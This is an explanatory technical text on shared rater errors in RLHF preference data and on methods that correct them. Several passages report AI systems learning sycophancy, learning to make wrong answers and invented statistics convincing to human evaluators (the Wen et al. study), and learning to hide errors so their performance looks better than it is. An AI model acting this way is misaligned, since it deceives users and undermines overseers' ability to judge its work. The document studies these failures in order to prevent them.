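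Detectors can also discard the most useful labels. Suppose an expert notices a gap forty lines into a proof and prefers a less polished but complete one. Most reward models would predict the opposite preference, so a detector may flag the label as an error, even though it may be the only label in the dataset that teaches the model to look for such gaps.

Even on easy material, removing contrary labels can exaggerate a preference. If careful raters split 80–20 on a kind of pair, the correct margin is $\log(80/20)=1.39$. Removing half of the minority's labels raises it to $\log(80/10)=2.08$, and removing all of them makes it infinite. If the 20 per cent hold different values, the filter also discards their views, as per-rater weights can. Yeh and Li warn that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints.

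Having trusted checkers review a sample of the flagged pairs guards against much of this, provided they have the knowledge or tools to see what the raters missed. If 60 of 100 randomly chosen flagged labels are wrong, the 95 per cent interval for the true share is about 50 to 70 per cent. In a dataset with a 20 per cent error rate, that result would support removing the flagged labels but would barely support flipping them. The checkers should sample each important kind of pair separately, and should keep a label if it reflects a difference in values rather than a mistake.

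## Errors that raters share

Robust losses, reliability scores and filters all work best when most labels on each kind of question are right. A majority vote shows what happens when they are not. If each of five independent raters is right with probability 0.8, at least three of them are right with probability

$$\binom53\,0.8^3\,0.2^2+\binom54\,0.8^4\,0.2+0.8^5=0.205+0.410+0.328=0.94.$$

If a kind of question misleads people so that each rater is right with probability 0.4, the same formula gives a probability of 0.32 that the majority of five raters is right, and adding more raters lowers it further.

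| Number of raters | Majority right, ordinary questions | Majority right, misleading questions | Average if 10% of questions mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 76% |
| 5 | 94% | 32% | 88% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 15% | 92% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% | 90% |

Moving from one rater to five raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on the misleading questions, which a developer who tracked only the average would miss. A reward model that pools similar pairs has the same problem. If 60% of the labels favour the worse response, the model learns a reward margin of 0.41 in that response's favour, and further labels only make this estimate more precise.

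### How training amplifies a shared error

A margin of 0.41 is small, but training a policy on it can have a large effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if a response has the flaw and 0 otherwise. Because the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ reweights responses by $e^{r/\beta}$, the share of flawed responses changes by

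$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\;e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

The flaw becomes more common if and only if flawed responses have a higher average value of $e^{r/\beta}$ than the others. Suppose that one in ten of the original model's responses repeats a user's false belief, and that raters favour those responses 60–40, which gives them 0.41 more reward. Their share then rises from 10 to 20 per cent with $\beta=0.5$, and to 87 per cent with $\beta=0.1$.

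Shared rater errors do even more harm under best-of-N sampling, because it picks the highest-scoring response regardless of the margin. If agreement with the user alone decides the score, the method returns a sycophantic response whenever at least one of the $N$ candidates is sycophantic. At $N=16$ that happens 81 per cent of the time, whether the margin is 0.41 or 4.

Light optimization can also give false reassurance. Suppose that responses that correct the user all score 0. Of the responses that agree, the most eloquent 5 per cent score 3 and the rest score −1. Agreement has the lower average reward, and at $\beta=2$ its share of responses falls from 10 to 8 per cent. But stronger optimization gives more weight to the few high scores, so the share rises to 13 per cent at $\beta=1$ and 69 per cent at $\beta=0.5$.

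The size of the change also depends on the starting model. If a share $p$ of its responses have the flaw, the change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so training does little to amplify a flaw that the model almost never shows. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favouring agreement were common in their experiments, and that this bias predicted which way the policy moved.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

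The best-known test with human evaluators is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, September 2024). The researchers trained two models with about 7 billion parameters each, small even then. One answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs for competition-style problems. The researchers could check answers to both tasks without relying on the evaluators.

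The experiments used three training rewards. For reading, one reward model was trained on people's judgements of arguments about the passages, and another on general chatbot preferences. For programming, there were too few human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that people mostly wrote a few simple tests, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63).

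The researchers then had people judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. People earned more for correct verdicts. The false-positive rate below is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as right, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

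| Task and training reward | False positives before | False positives after | All wrong verdicts before | All wrong verdicts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Human approval rose by 6 to 14 points across the three setups, while correctness barely changed. False positives rose by 24.1 points on the first reading setup and 18.3 points on programming. In the first reading setup, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. If every question had been equally misleading, a majority vote of five such evaluators would have been right about 34 per cent of the time.

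Carelessness does not explain the result. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Before training, the model's wrong arguments often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training they were consistent, and some contained invented statistics that readers found authoritative. Wrong programs had fewer helper functions and became harder to read, so programmers relied on tests. In one case the trained model's program passed every test the programmer wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the benchmark's tests, and programmers could see its mistake in the code.

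A model can learn to give convincing wrong answers without intending to deceive. Training makes high-reward answers more likely, and a convincing wrong answer scores as high as a right one if the reward doesn't distinguish between them. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and false positives rose much less.

A later re-examination weakens the reading result considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut each passage to about 480 tokens. GPT-4o classified 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened examples as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage. The policy therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could not have identified correct answers.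 In a rerun of the original setup, the policy gave the same answer letter about 98 per cent of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the general-preference setup with the newer Llama 3.1, full passages for both models, and reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. With the newer model but the old truncation, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the passage. They did not rerun the other reading setup or the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short. Wen's team told them that limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators rarely have time to check a long source.

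The experiment therefore shows what a policy learns when its reward contains almost no information about the truth, a harsher condition than most preference training. The human verdicts still matter, because the arguments persuaded evaluators who had the passages. The rerun doesn't settle whether ordinary training makes errors more convincing, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. The 28 per cent of answers that were still wrong may have become easier or harder to catch.

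*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some further evidence. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of a model's responses received the top rating of 5, a 48 per cent increase. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common on the Marketplace benchmark: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). These results do not measure how often people accepted false answers, but repeating the 2024 human study with a current model would do so.

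### Why labels alone cannot reveal a shared bias

It might seem that a developer could model the bias and estimate it from the labels along with the reward. Suppose that 60 per cent of raters choose the fluent answer with the wrong dose in the earlier medicine example. Two accounts predict the same labels:

- Raters value the right dose by a margin of 1.00, but fluency biases them by 1.41: $\sigma(-1.00+1.41)=0.60$.
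- Raters value fluency by a margin of 0.41 and have no bias: $\sigma(0.41+0)=0.60$.

Under the first account, the best policy gives the right dose, and under the second, it gives the fluent answer. A million more labels would make the 60 per cent estimate more precise but would not help to decide between the accounts.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, the rule that turns the reward into behaviour, including every bias. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. Even someone who could predict a person's every action would therefore learn nothing about the reward without an assumption about the planner. The paper deals with sequential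 decisions, but the result also applies to preference labels, because a comparison is a decision with two possible actions.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not help, because three absurd accounts are among the simplest. Applied to raters, they are:

- Raters want exactly what they choose, and never make a mistake.
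- Raters want nothing, and choose out of habit.
- Raters want the opposite of what they choose, and always pick the worse response.

A short program can construct each of these accounts from the behaviour alone. A realistic account has to include much more, such as why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The argument that realistic accounts are more complex is informal, and the whole result assumes that simplicity is measured in a reasonable programming language. The ordinary reward model uses the first account, with some random noise added. The third account is the sign ambiguity that arose with reversed raters.

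Separating the reward from the bias therefore requires something besides the labels. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, a belief about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. A medical reference can establish which dose is right, but this is evidence about the reward only if raters would rather have a correct dose than a fluent answer, which hardly anyone would dispute. A developer could also tell the raters the right dose and ask again. If 90 per cent then chose the hesitant answer, this would support the first account, provided that informed choices reflect what people want better than uninformed ones do. For a question such as how warm a response should be, it is much less clear what raters would need to learn before their choices counted as informed.

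### How much a wrong assumption costs

No assumption about raters will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small mistake in the assumption can cause a large mistake in the reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this for demonstrations, where a person performs a task and the learner infers the goal. It measures error in the human model as the KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and the behaviour the learner assumes.

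In the worst case, a small error in the learner's model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, and any tolerance however small, it is possible to construct a person whose behaviour stays within that tolerance of the learner's model everywhere, yet for whom the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half the largest possible value. For example, suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the learner sees a single choice, 1. The learner concludes that the person likes high numbers. In fact the person likes low ones, but greatly overvalues a range of options around 1 that is so narrow that it hardly affects how far their behaviour diverges from the model.

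Hong and colleagues point out that no natural bias would fall exactly on the actions the learner happened to see. The construction also needs a continuum of actions, and a comparison offers only two. A milder version is possible in comparisons where raters strongly favour one response. If raters choose the better response 99 per cent of the time but are modelled as doing so 99.9 per cent of the time, the divergence is only 0.014, but the margins are 4.6 and 6.9, a difference of 2.3. On an evenly split pair, the same divergence corresponds to a change in margin of only 0.34.

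Their second theorem is more encouraging. It requires the log-probability of every action to be strongly concave in the reward parameters $\theta$, which means that it curves downwards by at least some constant $c>0$. The error then satisfies

$$\mathbb E\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac2c\;\mathbb E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{real behaviour}\,\|\,\text{assumed behaviour})\big],$$

where $\theta^*$ is the true reward, $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred one, and the divergence is calculated at the true reward. With unlimited data the reason is simple. At the true reward, the learner's average loss exceeds the lowest conceivable loss by exactly the divergence, so no other reward can improve on it by more than that. Because of the curvature, the true reward's loss exceeds the best-fitting reward's by at least $c/2$ times the squared distance between them. The distance therefore cannot be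 large unless the divergence is.

For Bradley–Terry comparisons with a single unknown margin, $c$ is the smallest value of $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$ over the possible margins. It is 0.20 if margins stay within 1 and 0.018 if they reach 4, which makes the guarantee about eleven times weaker. With many unknowns, each pair provides information about only one combination of them, so the curvature has to come from the whole dataset.

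In the medicine example, the learner assumes no bias and predicts that 27 per cent of raters will choose the fluent answer, but 60 per cent do. The divergence between the predicted and actual choices is 0.24, for which the bound allows an error of up to 1.56 in the margin. The actual error is 1.41, enough to reverse the ranking. The theorem guarantees little when raters share a strong bias, because ignoring that bias makes the model of the rater very inaccurate.

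Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship with ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. The error in the inferred reward fell steadily as the researchers moved the assumed behaviour from near-perfect piloting towards a model of how these people actually flew. The only unknown was the position of the pad, so the test was much simpler in that respect than learning a reward model for text.

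### When a known bias helps

Biased behaviour can be more informative than perfectly rational behaviour if the learner knows the bias. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, such as short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control. When the learner knew the kind of irrationality and its strength, seven of the eight were more informative than perfect rationality at some setting.

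In a driving simulation, for example, drivers who planned far ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever speed they preferred. Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed swerved off the road to overtake, which revealed their preference. With four possible rewards, demonstrations from the most short-sighted driver gave 0.696 nats of information about the reward, out of a maximum of 1.39, while those from the most far-sighted driver gave 0.004.

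A learner that treated systematically biased people as rational apart from random noise could draw worse conclusions than if it had ignored their demonstrations and kept its prior. The loss from this wrong assumption was much larger than the differences between kinds of irrationality. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias did better than one that assumed random noise, even without knowing the bias's exact strength.

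These demonstrations were simulated, but the main point carries over to comparisons. One of the paper's proofs uses a single choice between two actions and relies on the fact, discussed earlier, that random mistakes can reveal the size of a preference. Systematic bias can help in a similar way. Suppose that the right dose is worth a margin of 4 and that a fluency bias of 4 cancels it, so raters split evenly. If the developer knows the bias, each label is about 14 times as informative about the margin as a label from unbiased raters, who would nearly all agree. If the developer assumes no bias, the two answers look equally good. Guessing a bias of 3 gives a margin of 3, which is much closer to the true value of 4. Any guess between 0 and 8 is better than ignoring the bias, but a guess above 8 is worse.

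Correcting a shared bias is difficult because developers must first know what the bias is. The simulations specified it, but in practice developers cannot identify it from labels alone, as the two accounts of the medicine example showed. They have to measure it using other information, as they can with biases towards length or style.

### Options the rater never considered

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger packet beside it. If a robot assumes the shopper saw both packets, it concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

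The researchers simulated demonstrations on small grids and sorted the robot's mistakes about the person's options into five classes, according to how the real and assumed options overlapped and whether the best option was available. Some mistakes caused no loss on average. Loss was highest when the person could not choose the best option and the robot's assumed options left out some of the real ones. The average loss in that class was 2.06, compared with 0.23 and almost zero in the two neighbouring classes. In this class, a person who picks the best of a bad set can appear to have picked the worst option of all, and the robot then infers the opposite of the true reward. Assuming too many options was generally safer than assuming too few.

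This result carries over least directly, because in a comparison the options are the two responses on the screen, as Freedman, Shah and Dragan note. But it is uncertain how much of each response the rater read. A rater who stops reading a proof before the gap in line 40 compares only the openings of the two proofs, yet the reward model is trained as if the label compared them in full. If most raters stop at the same place, their labels will agree. Recording how far each rater scrolled, or asking raters to mark the passage that decided their choice, would give the developer some evidence of what they compared.

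## Correcting errors that follow a pattern

Because labels alone cannot show whether raters share a preference or a bias, correcting a shared error takes knowledge from outside the labels. The methods differ in what the developer has to know:

| What the developer knows | How training uses it |
|---|---|
| A feature of the comparison should not affect the answer | Fits the feature's effect, then leaves it out of the score |
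| A certain change does not improve a response | Adds pairs in which the changed response loses |
| Certain properties of a pair make a wrong label more likely | Estimates an error rate for each pair |
| Raters could not judge something, or held a particular belief about it | Relies less on the label, or reinterprets it |
| The correct labels for a sample of pairs | Measures the error rate for each type of pair |

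### Features that should not matter

The side of the screen on which a response appears has nothing to do with its quality, so any effect it has on the labels is an error. The simplest correction adds a position term $b$ to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma(m+b\,s),$$

where $m$ is A's margin over B, and $s$ is 1 if A is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. Suppose raters choose A 80 per cent of the time when it is on the left and 60 per cent when it is on the right. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, so $m+b=1.39$ and $m-b=0.41$, which gives $m=0.90$ and $b=0.49$. At scoring time the developer sets $b$ to zero and keeps the margin of 0.90, which corresponds to a preference of 71 per cent. If A had always been on the left, a model without the position term would have learned a margin of 1.39.

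If A had appeared on each side equally often, the ordinary loss would have given 0.85 from the average share of 70 per cent, which is almost the same. A position term is therefore most useful for data collected without properly shuffling the responses.

FactorBT, a 2019 model for crowdsourced comparisons, treats such features as an alternative to judging. Rater $j$ prefers $y_1$ with probability

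$$a_j\,\sigma(r_1-r_2)+(1-a_j)\,\sigma(w_j\cdot f),$$

where $f$ lists features such as screen position. With probability $a_j$ the rater compares the responses, and otherwise the features decide. Only the rewards $r$ enter the final score.

Suppose a rater compares the responses in 80 per cent of pairs and, in the rest, chooses the left response 90 per cent of the time regardless of quality. Moving any response from right to left raises its chance of winning by $0.2\times(0.9-0.1)=0.16$. A rater who compares the responses in 60 per cent of pairs and otherwise chooses left 70 per cent of the time produces the same gap of 16 points. Their accuracy on pairs where one response is obviously better distinguishes them. Averaged over both positions, the first rater gets 90 per cent of these pairs right and the second gets 80 per cent.

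BARP, a 2024 model, handles raters who favour or disfavour a group of items. If $g$ is 1 for items in the group and 0 for others, and $b_j$ is rater $j$'s bias, the probability of preferring $y_1$ is

$$\sigma\big((r_1+b_jg_1)-(r_2+b_jg_2)\big).$$

Suppose the group consists of answers formatted as lists, and three raters give such answers undeserved bonuses of 1.1, 0.5 and 0.2. The labels show how far the raters differ from each other but not their average bias, because adding a constant to every $b_j$ and subtracting it from the reward of every list leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If the developer assumes that the biases average zero, the estimated biases are 0.5, −0.1 and −0.4, and the learned reward of every list is 0.6 too high. BARP's formula can therefore correct differences between raters, but correcting the bias they all share requires a further assumption.

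### When length is partly quality

Length raises the same problem because it is a property of the response itself, and longer answers often do contain more information. In *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) found that chosen responses were generally longer than rejected ones in 14 common preference datasets. They also had ten reward models score concise, ordinary and detailed answers from GPT-4. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest.

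With GPT-4 as the judge, an answer pasted three times in a row lost to the original more often than it won, and so did answers full of broad, unrelated details. This is only indirect evidence about people, but it suggests that they prefer longer answers partly for the extra information.

Setting a reward model's length term to zero removes the value of useful content that comes with length, as well as the raters' bias toward length. Suppose every 100 words of useful content add 0.3 to the true reward, and raters add another 0.2 for the length itself. A single length term combines the two into 0.5 per 100 words. A 300-word answer that is truly 0.6 better than a 100-word one then scores 1.0 higher with the term and no higher without it.

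A developer can find the undeserved part by padding some responses with 200 words that add no information and asking raters to compare them with the originals. If the padded versions win 60 per cent of the time, their margin is 0.41, or about 0.2 per 100 words. Subtracting only that amount leaves the 0.3 that reflects content. This assumes that an unbiased rater would be indifferent to padding. If such a rater would dislike it, the true bias is larger than 0.2.

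Another difficulty is that a neural reward model can compute length from the text. If the full score is $r(x,y)+w\,L(y)$, where $L$ is the length, any part of the length effect can shift from $w\,L(y)$ into $r$ without changing the predictions. Deleting the $w\,L(y)$ term might then remove all of the bias or none of it.

Some methods therefore penalise any correlation between the quality score and length. *Disentangling Length Bias In Preference Learning Via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) objects that this is not always reasonable, since length is part of quality when the prompt asks for a certain length. Removing a linear correlation also doesn't guarantee that the score is independent of length.

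They measured the problem on OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations, where 59.8 per cent of the chosen responses in the test set were longer than the rejected ones. They trained reward models and then replaced each test prompt with an empty or unrelated one. Nearly all the models still picked the chosen response more than 60 per cent of the time, and they made the same choice as with the original prompt on over 85 per cent of pairs. Length probably explains much of this, because scores rose almost linearly with length, but a model can also recognise fluent writing without the prompt. When both responses suited the prompt but only one obeyed its length limit, the models did no better than chance.

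Their remedy, the response-conditioned Bradley–Terry model (Rc-BT), adds training data with length instructions. A comparison conditioned on the response keeps one response $y$ and varies the prompt. If $y$ obeys the length limit in prompt $x_1$ and breaks the one in $x_2$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x_1,y)-r(x_2,y)\big).$$

For example, a 120-word answer should score higher under "use at most 150 words" than under "use at most 50 words". Because the response is the same on both sides, a bonus for length alone cancels, and the model can fit the label only by checking the length against the instruction. This also means the comparison doesn't directly penalise a length bonus the model has already learned. That bonus can shrink only indirectly, as the model learns to treat length as something a prompt can ask for. Cai and colleagues report that their method reduced length bias and improved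 adherence to length instructions across several models and datasets, both in reward models and in a version for DPO.

### Adding contrast pairs

Contrast pairs show the model directly that a feature does not make a response better. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote 100 responses to strengthen it, then rewrote them again to remove it. Because GPT-4o rewrote both versions, side effects of rewriting are less likely to explain the result. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

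The researchers compared these judgements with those of four reward models trained on the Skywork preference data. The reward models preferred the version with the stronger feature in more than 60 per cent of cases on average, with rates of 89.5 per cent for lists and 60.1 per cent for length. They disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs overall, and on more than 50 per cent for jargon and vagueness, which is worse than chance. Language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

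The training labels were skewed in the same direction, but less strongly. In 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one response used a list, that response was chosen 65.5 per cent of the time. The share for jargon was 54.4 per cent. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat these labels as human choices, although Skywork combines several sources, including the corrective dataset OffsetBias.

On the rewritten pairs, people slightly disfavoured the features on average (a correlation of −0.12 with preference), while reward models tended to score responses with them higher (+0.36). A 54.4 per cent share for jargon corresponds to a margin of only 0.18, so the models seem to have exaggerated a weak pattern, or learned it from other qualities that often accompany jargon.

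To correct the models, the researchers looked for training pairs in which neither response had the feature. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected response $y_l$ into a version $y_l^{+}$ that did, and the new pair entered training with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l^{+})\big).$$

They mixed these pairs with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, so that the training data would not become too unusual. Fine-tuning on the mixture changed the reward models' disagreement with people as follows:

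| Feature | Change in disagreement, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List structure | +4.7 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, while scores on RewardBench stayed about the same. With 100 pairs per feature, the three smallest changes could be due to chance. But Bharadwaj and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the two increases. Before the correction, the reward models chose lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic responses less often, so there was no excess for the new pairs to remove.

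The loss itself has no tendency to stop at the right place. Suppose the original data contain $N$ pairs of otherwise equal responses, of which raters chose the list in 65.5 per cent. The reward model learns a list bonus of $w=0.64$. Now add $M$ contrast pairs in which the winner is better by a margin of 2 and the loser is a list. With that margin fixed, training settles where the two pressures balance:

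$$N\big(0.655-\sigma(w)\big)=M\,\sigma(w-2).$$

The bonus disappears at 1.3 contrast pairs per original pair. With twice as many, it becomes a penalty of 0.32. Developers should therefore choose the number of contrast pairs by checking how often people prefer the feature when everything else is equal, rather than assuming they never do.

### Predicting which labels are wrong

Flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO) needs less specific knowledge. The developer lists properties that might make errors more likely, and the method learns how much each one matters. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, the probability of the recorded label on pair $i$ is

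$$(1-\varepsilon_i)\,p_i+\varepsilon_i\,(1-p_i),\qquad \varepsilon_i=\sigma(\omega\cdot h_i+\omega_0),$$

where $p_i$ is the policy's own probability for that label, and the weights $\omega$ turn the pair's properties $h_i$ into an error rate. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. It is the exact likelihood for a known error rate, except that each pair now has its own rate.

The list $h_i$ contains six numbers. Three are the averages, over the two responses, of length, log-probability under the policy, and implicit reward. The other three are the absolute differences between the responses on the same measures. Long answers may tire raters, for example, and improbable text may be hard to follow.

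Training alternates between the two parts:

1. Use the language model's predictions from early in training, before it has memorised wrong labels, to fit the weights $\omega$. This is the warm-up.
2. Update $\omega$ for a fixed number of batches, for example 20.
3. Update the policy for a fixed number of batches, for example 50, using the current error rates. Then return to step 2.

If $\varepsilon_i$ is above one half, the gradient changes direction, and training treats the recorded loser as the probable winner. At a margin of zero, the gradient weight is 0.30 for a label with $\varepsilon_i=0.2$, zero for $\varepsilon_i=0.5$, and −0.30 for $\varepsilon_i=0.8$.

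FA-DPO did very well on simulated errors. With 40 per cent of labels flipped according to properties of the pair, the results were:

| Model and dataset | Measure | DPO | Best other method | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | Accuracy | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| | Win rate | 64.4% | 67.3% | 69.8% |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | Accuracy | 58.6% | 62.0% | 98.8% |
| | Win rate | 26.9% | 54.1% | 78.6% |
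| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | Accuracy | 65.0% | 66.6% | 78.9% |
| | Win rate | 56.1% | 56.1% | 68.5% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | Accuracy | 62.1% | 64.4% | 78.5% |
| | Win rate | 35.4% | 45.0% | 59.0% |

The simulation favoured FA-DPO, however, because the errors followed a fixed rule of the same general form as the one FA-DPO fits. The researchers generated the errors with a logistic model of the pair's properties and flipped a label whenever the model's output exceeded 0.8. To make the test harder, they let FA-DPO use only the length properties. Even so, Pythia's accuracy on UltraFeedback was higher with 40 per cent of labels flipped than with 10 per cent (70.8 against 67.2), which suggests that the method mostly found the rule and undid it.

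Real raters' errors are unlikely to follow such a regular pattern. On the original UltraFeedback labels, Pythia reached an accuracy of 73.1 per cent with FA-DPO, compared with 68.2 with DPO and 70.8 with the best competing method, but FA-DPO's win rate of 66.9 per cent was no better than DPO's 67.0.

The difficult part is telling errors from preferences. The same labels can fit a strong preference with many errors or a weaker preference with no errors. Reversing every preference and replacing every error rate $\varepsilon_i$ with $1-\varepsilon_i$ also leaves the likelihood unchanged.

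Two theorems in the paper each solve half of this problem. The first, mentioned earlier, shows that the true preferences can be recovered if the error rates are known. The second shows that gradient descent quickly finds the best $\omega$ if the policy's preference probabilities are already correct and the properties vary independently enough. Neither theorem covers the real situation, in which both the error rates and the true preferences are unknown. Fitting $\omega$ is an ordinary logistic regression, with a single minimum, only if the true preferences are all certain.

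In practice, FA-DPO separates the two parts in two ways. It makes errors depend on only six numbers, through a simple formula, while preferences can depend on the whole text. It also starts from a language model that already has some idea of which responses are better, and the warm-up makes use of this. With 20 per cent of HH_Golden labels flipped and 20 batches for each part, accuracy was 98.6 per cent with the warm-up and 85.0 per cent without it. However, if the model has the same bias as the raters at the start, its early predictions will match the wrong labels.

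FA-DPO also can't directly represent a preference for long answers. Raters with this bias make mistakes when the shorter answer is better, but not when the longer one is. The properties in $h_i$ don't depend on which answer is better, so FA-DPO assigns both cases the same error rate. A length term or contrast pairs would handle this bias better.

### What raters could judge or believed

Sometimes a developer knows that raters lack the expertise or time to judge a certain kind of pair, but can't say which way they lean. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper by Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, proposes using this knowledge to adjust the Bradley–Terry model according to how well a rater's feedback on a pair is likely to match what the rater really values. In a setting where raters were likely to judge badly, the resulting preference models gave more weight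 to qualities such as factual accuracy than models from existing methods did.

The same three researchers published *Reliability-Aware Preference Learning for LLM Reward Models* (RAPL) in 2025. It appears to be the fuller version of the same project, since it also aims to rely less on labels where raters are expected to do badly.

A natural way to make this adjustment is to use the earlier rationality model, $\sigma(\rho m)$, with a reliability $\rho$ for each pair instead of each rater. A developer could estimate $\rho$ from raters' accuracy on similar questions with known answers.

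Suppose the quality in question is factual accuracy. On 1,000 difficult pairs, 60 per cent of labels favour the inaccurate response. On 100 easy pairs, 80 per cent favour the accurate one. If accuracy is worth the same margin in both groups, training on all 1,100 labels with the ordinary loss gives a margin of −0.26, which rewards inaccuracy. With $\rho=0.1$ for the difficult pairs and 1 for the easy ones, the learned margin is 0.76. Ignoring the difficult pairs would give 1.39.

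The adjustment depends on the two groups sharing a reward. If the model can learn a separate margin for the difficult pairs, fitting a 60 per cent vote for the inaccurate response with $\rho=0.1$ gives a margin of $-0.41/0.1=-4.1$. Lowering the reliability then makes the learned error ten times as large, though the model also needs many more labels to learn it. For such pairs it is safer to set $\rho$ to zero than to a small positive number, because a low reliability describes raters who are nearly guessing and these raters favour the inaccurate response.

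A more ambitious approach reconstructs what the rater believed. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study raters who see only part of what an AI system did. If $o_1$ and $o_2$ are what the rater sees and $G$ is the total reward of what actually happened, the choice depends on the reward the rater expects:

$$P(1\succ2)=\sigma\big(\mathbb E[G\mid o_1]-\mathbb E[G\mid o_2]\big),$$

where both expectations use the rater's beliefs. For example, suppose raters read an agent's log but can't run its program. After a clean log they think the program works with probability 0.9, and after a log with one visible error, 0.6. They choose the clean log 77 per cent of the time, a margin of 1.2. An ordinary reward model concludes that a clean log is worth 1.2. A learner that knows the raters' beliefs divides 1.2 by the difference of 0.3 and concludes that a working program is worth 4.

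The difference matters if the agent has been hiding its errors. If programs with clean logs actually work only half the time, and those with a visible error work 60 per cent of the time, the programs with a visible error are better by $4\times0.1=0.4$. Lang and colleagues prove conditions under which ordinary training produces policies that make their performance look better than it is, put excessive effort into making an impression, or both. They also show that knowing the raters' beliefs fully determines the reward in some cases but leaves it ambiguous in others.

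The weak point of this approach is that it requires knowing the raters' beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) reduces the need for a precise belief model by introducing a weaker requirement, called belief model covering. It suggests building belief models from the internal representations of large pretrained models, but calls this proposal preliminary.

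### Gold labels for each type of pair

The most direct evidence about a shared error is a sample of pairs that experts have labelled. From this sample, the developer estimates a separate error rate $\varepsilon_t$ for each type of pair $t$, such as medical questions or long proofs, and uses it in the exact likelihood. A single average correction failed in the earlier example of correctness and politeness, but separate rates restore the true margins of 2.20 and 1.00.

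When the error rate is near one half, small errors in estimating it can change the restored margin a lot. At the 40 per cent error rate for correctness, flipped labels turn a true 90 per cent preference into a recorded share of 58 per cent. With 200 gold labels, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 3.5 points. An estimate of 37 per cent gives a margin of 1.44, while an estimate of 42 per cent gives a preference of 100 per cent and an infinite margin. For such pairs, money is better spent on new expert labels than on a more elaborate formula.

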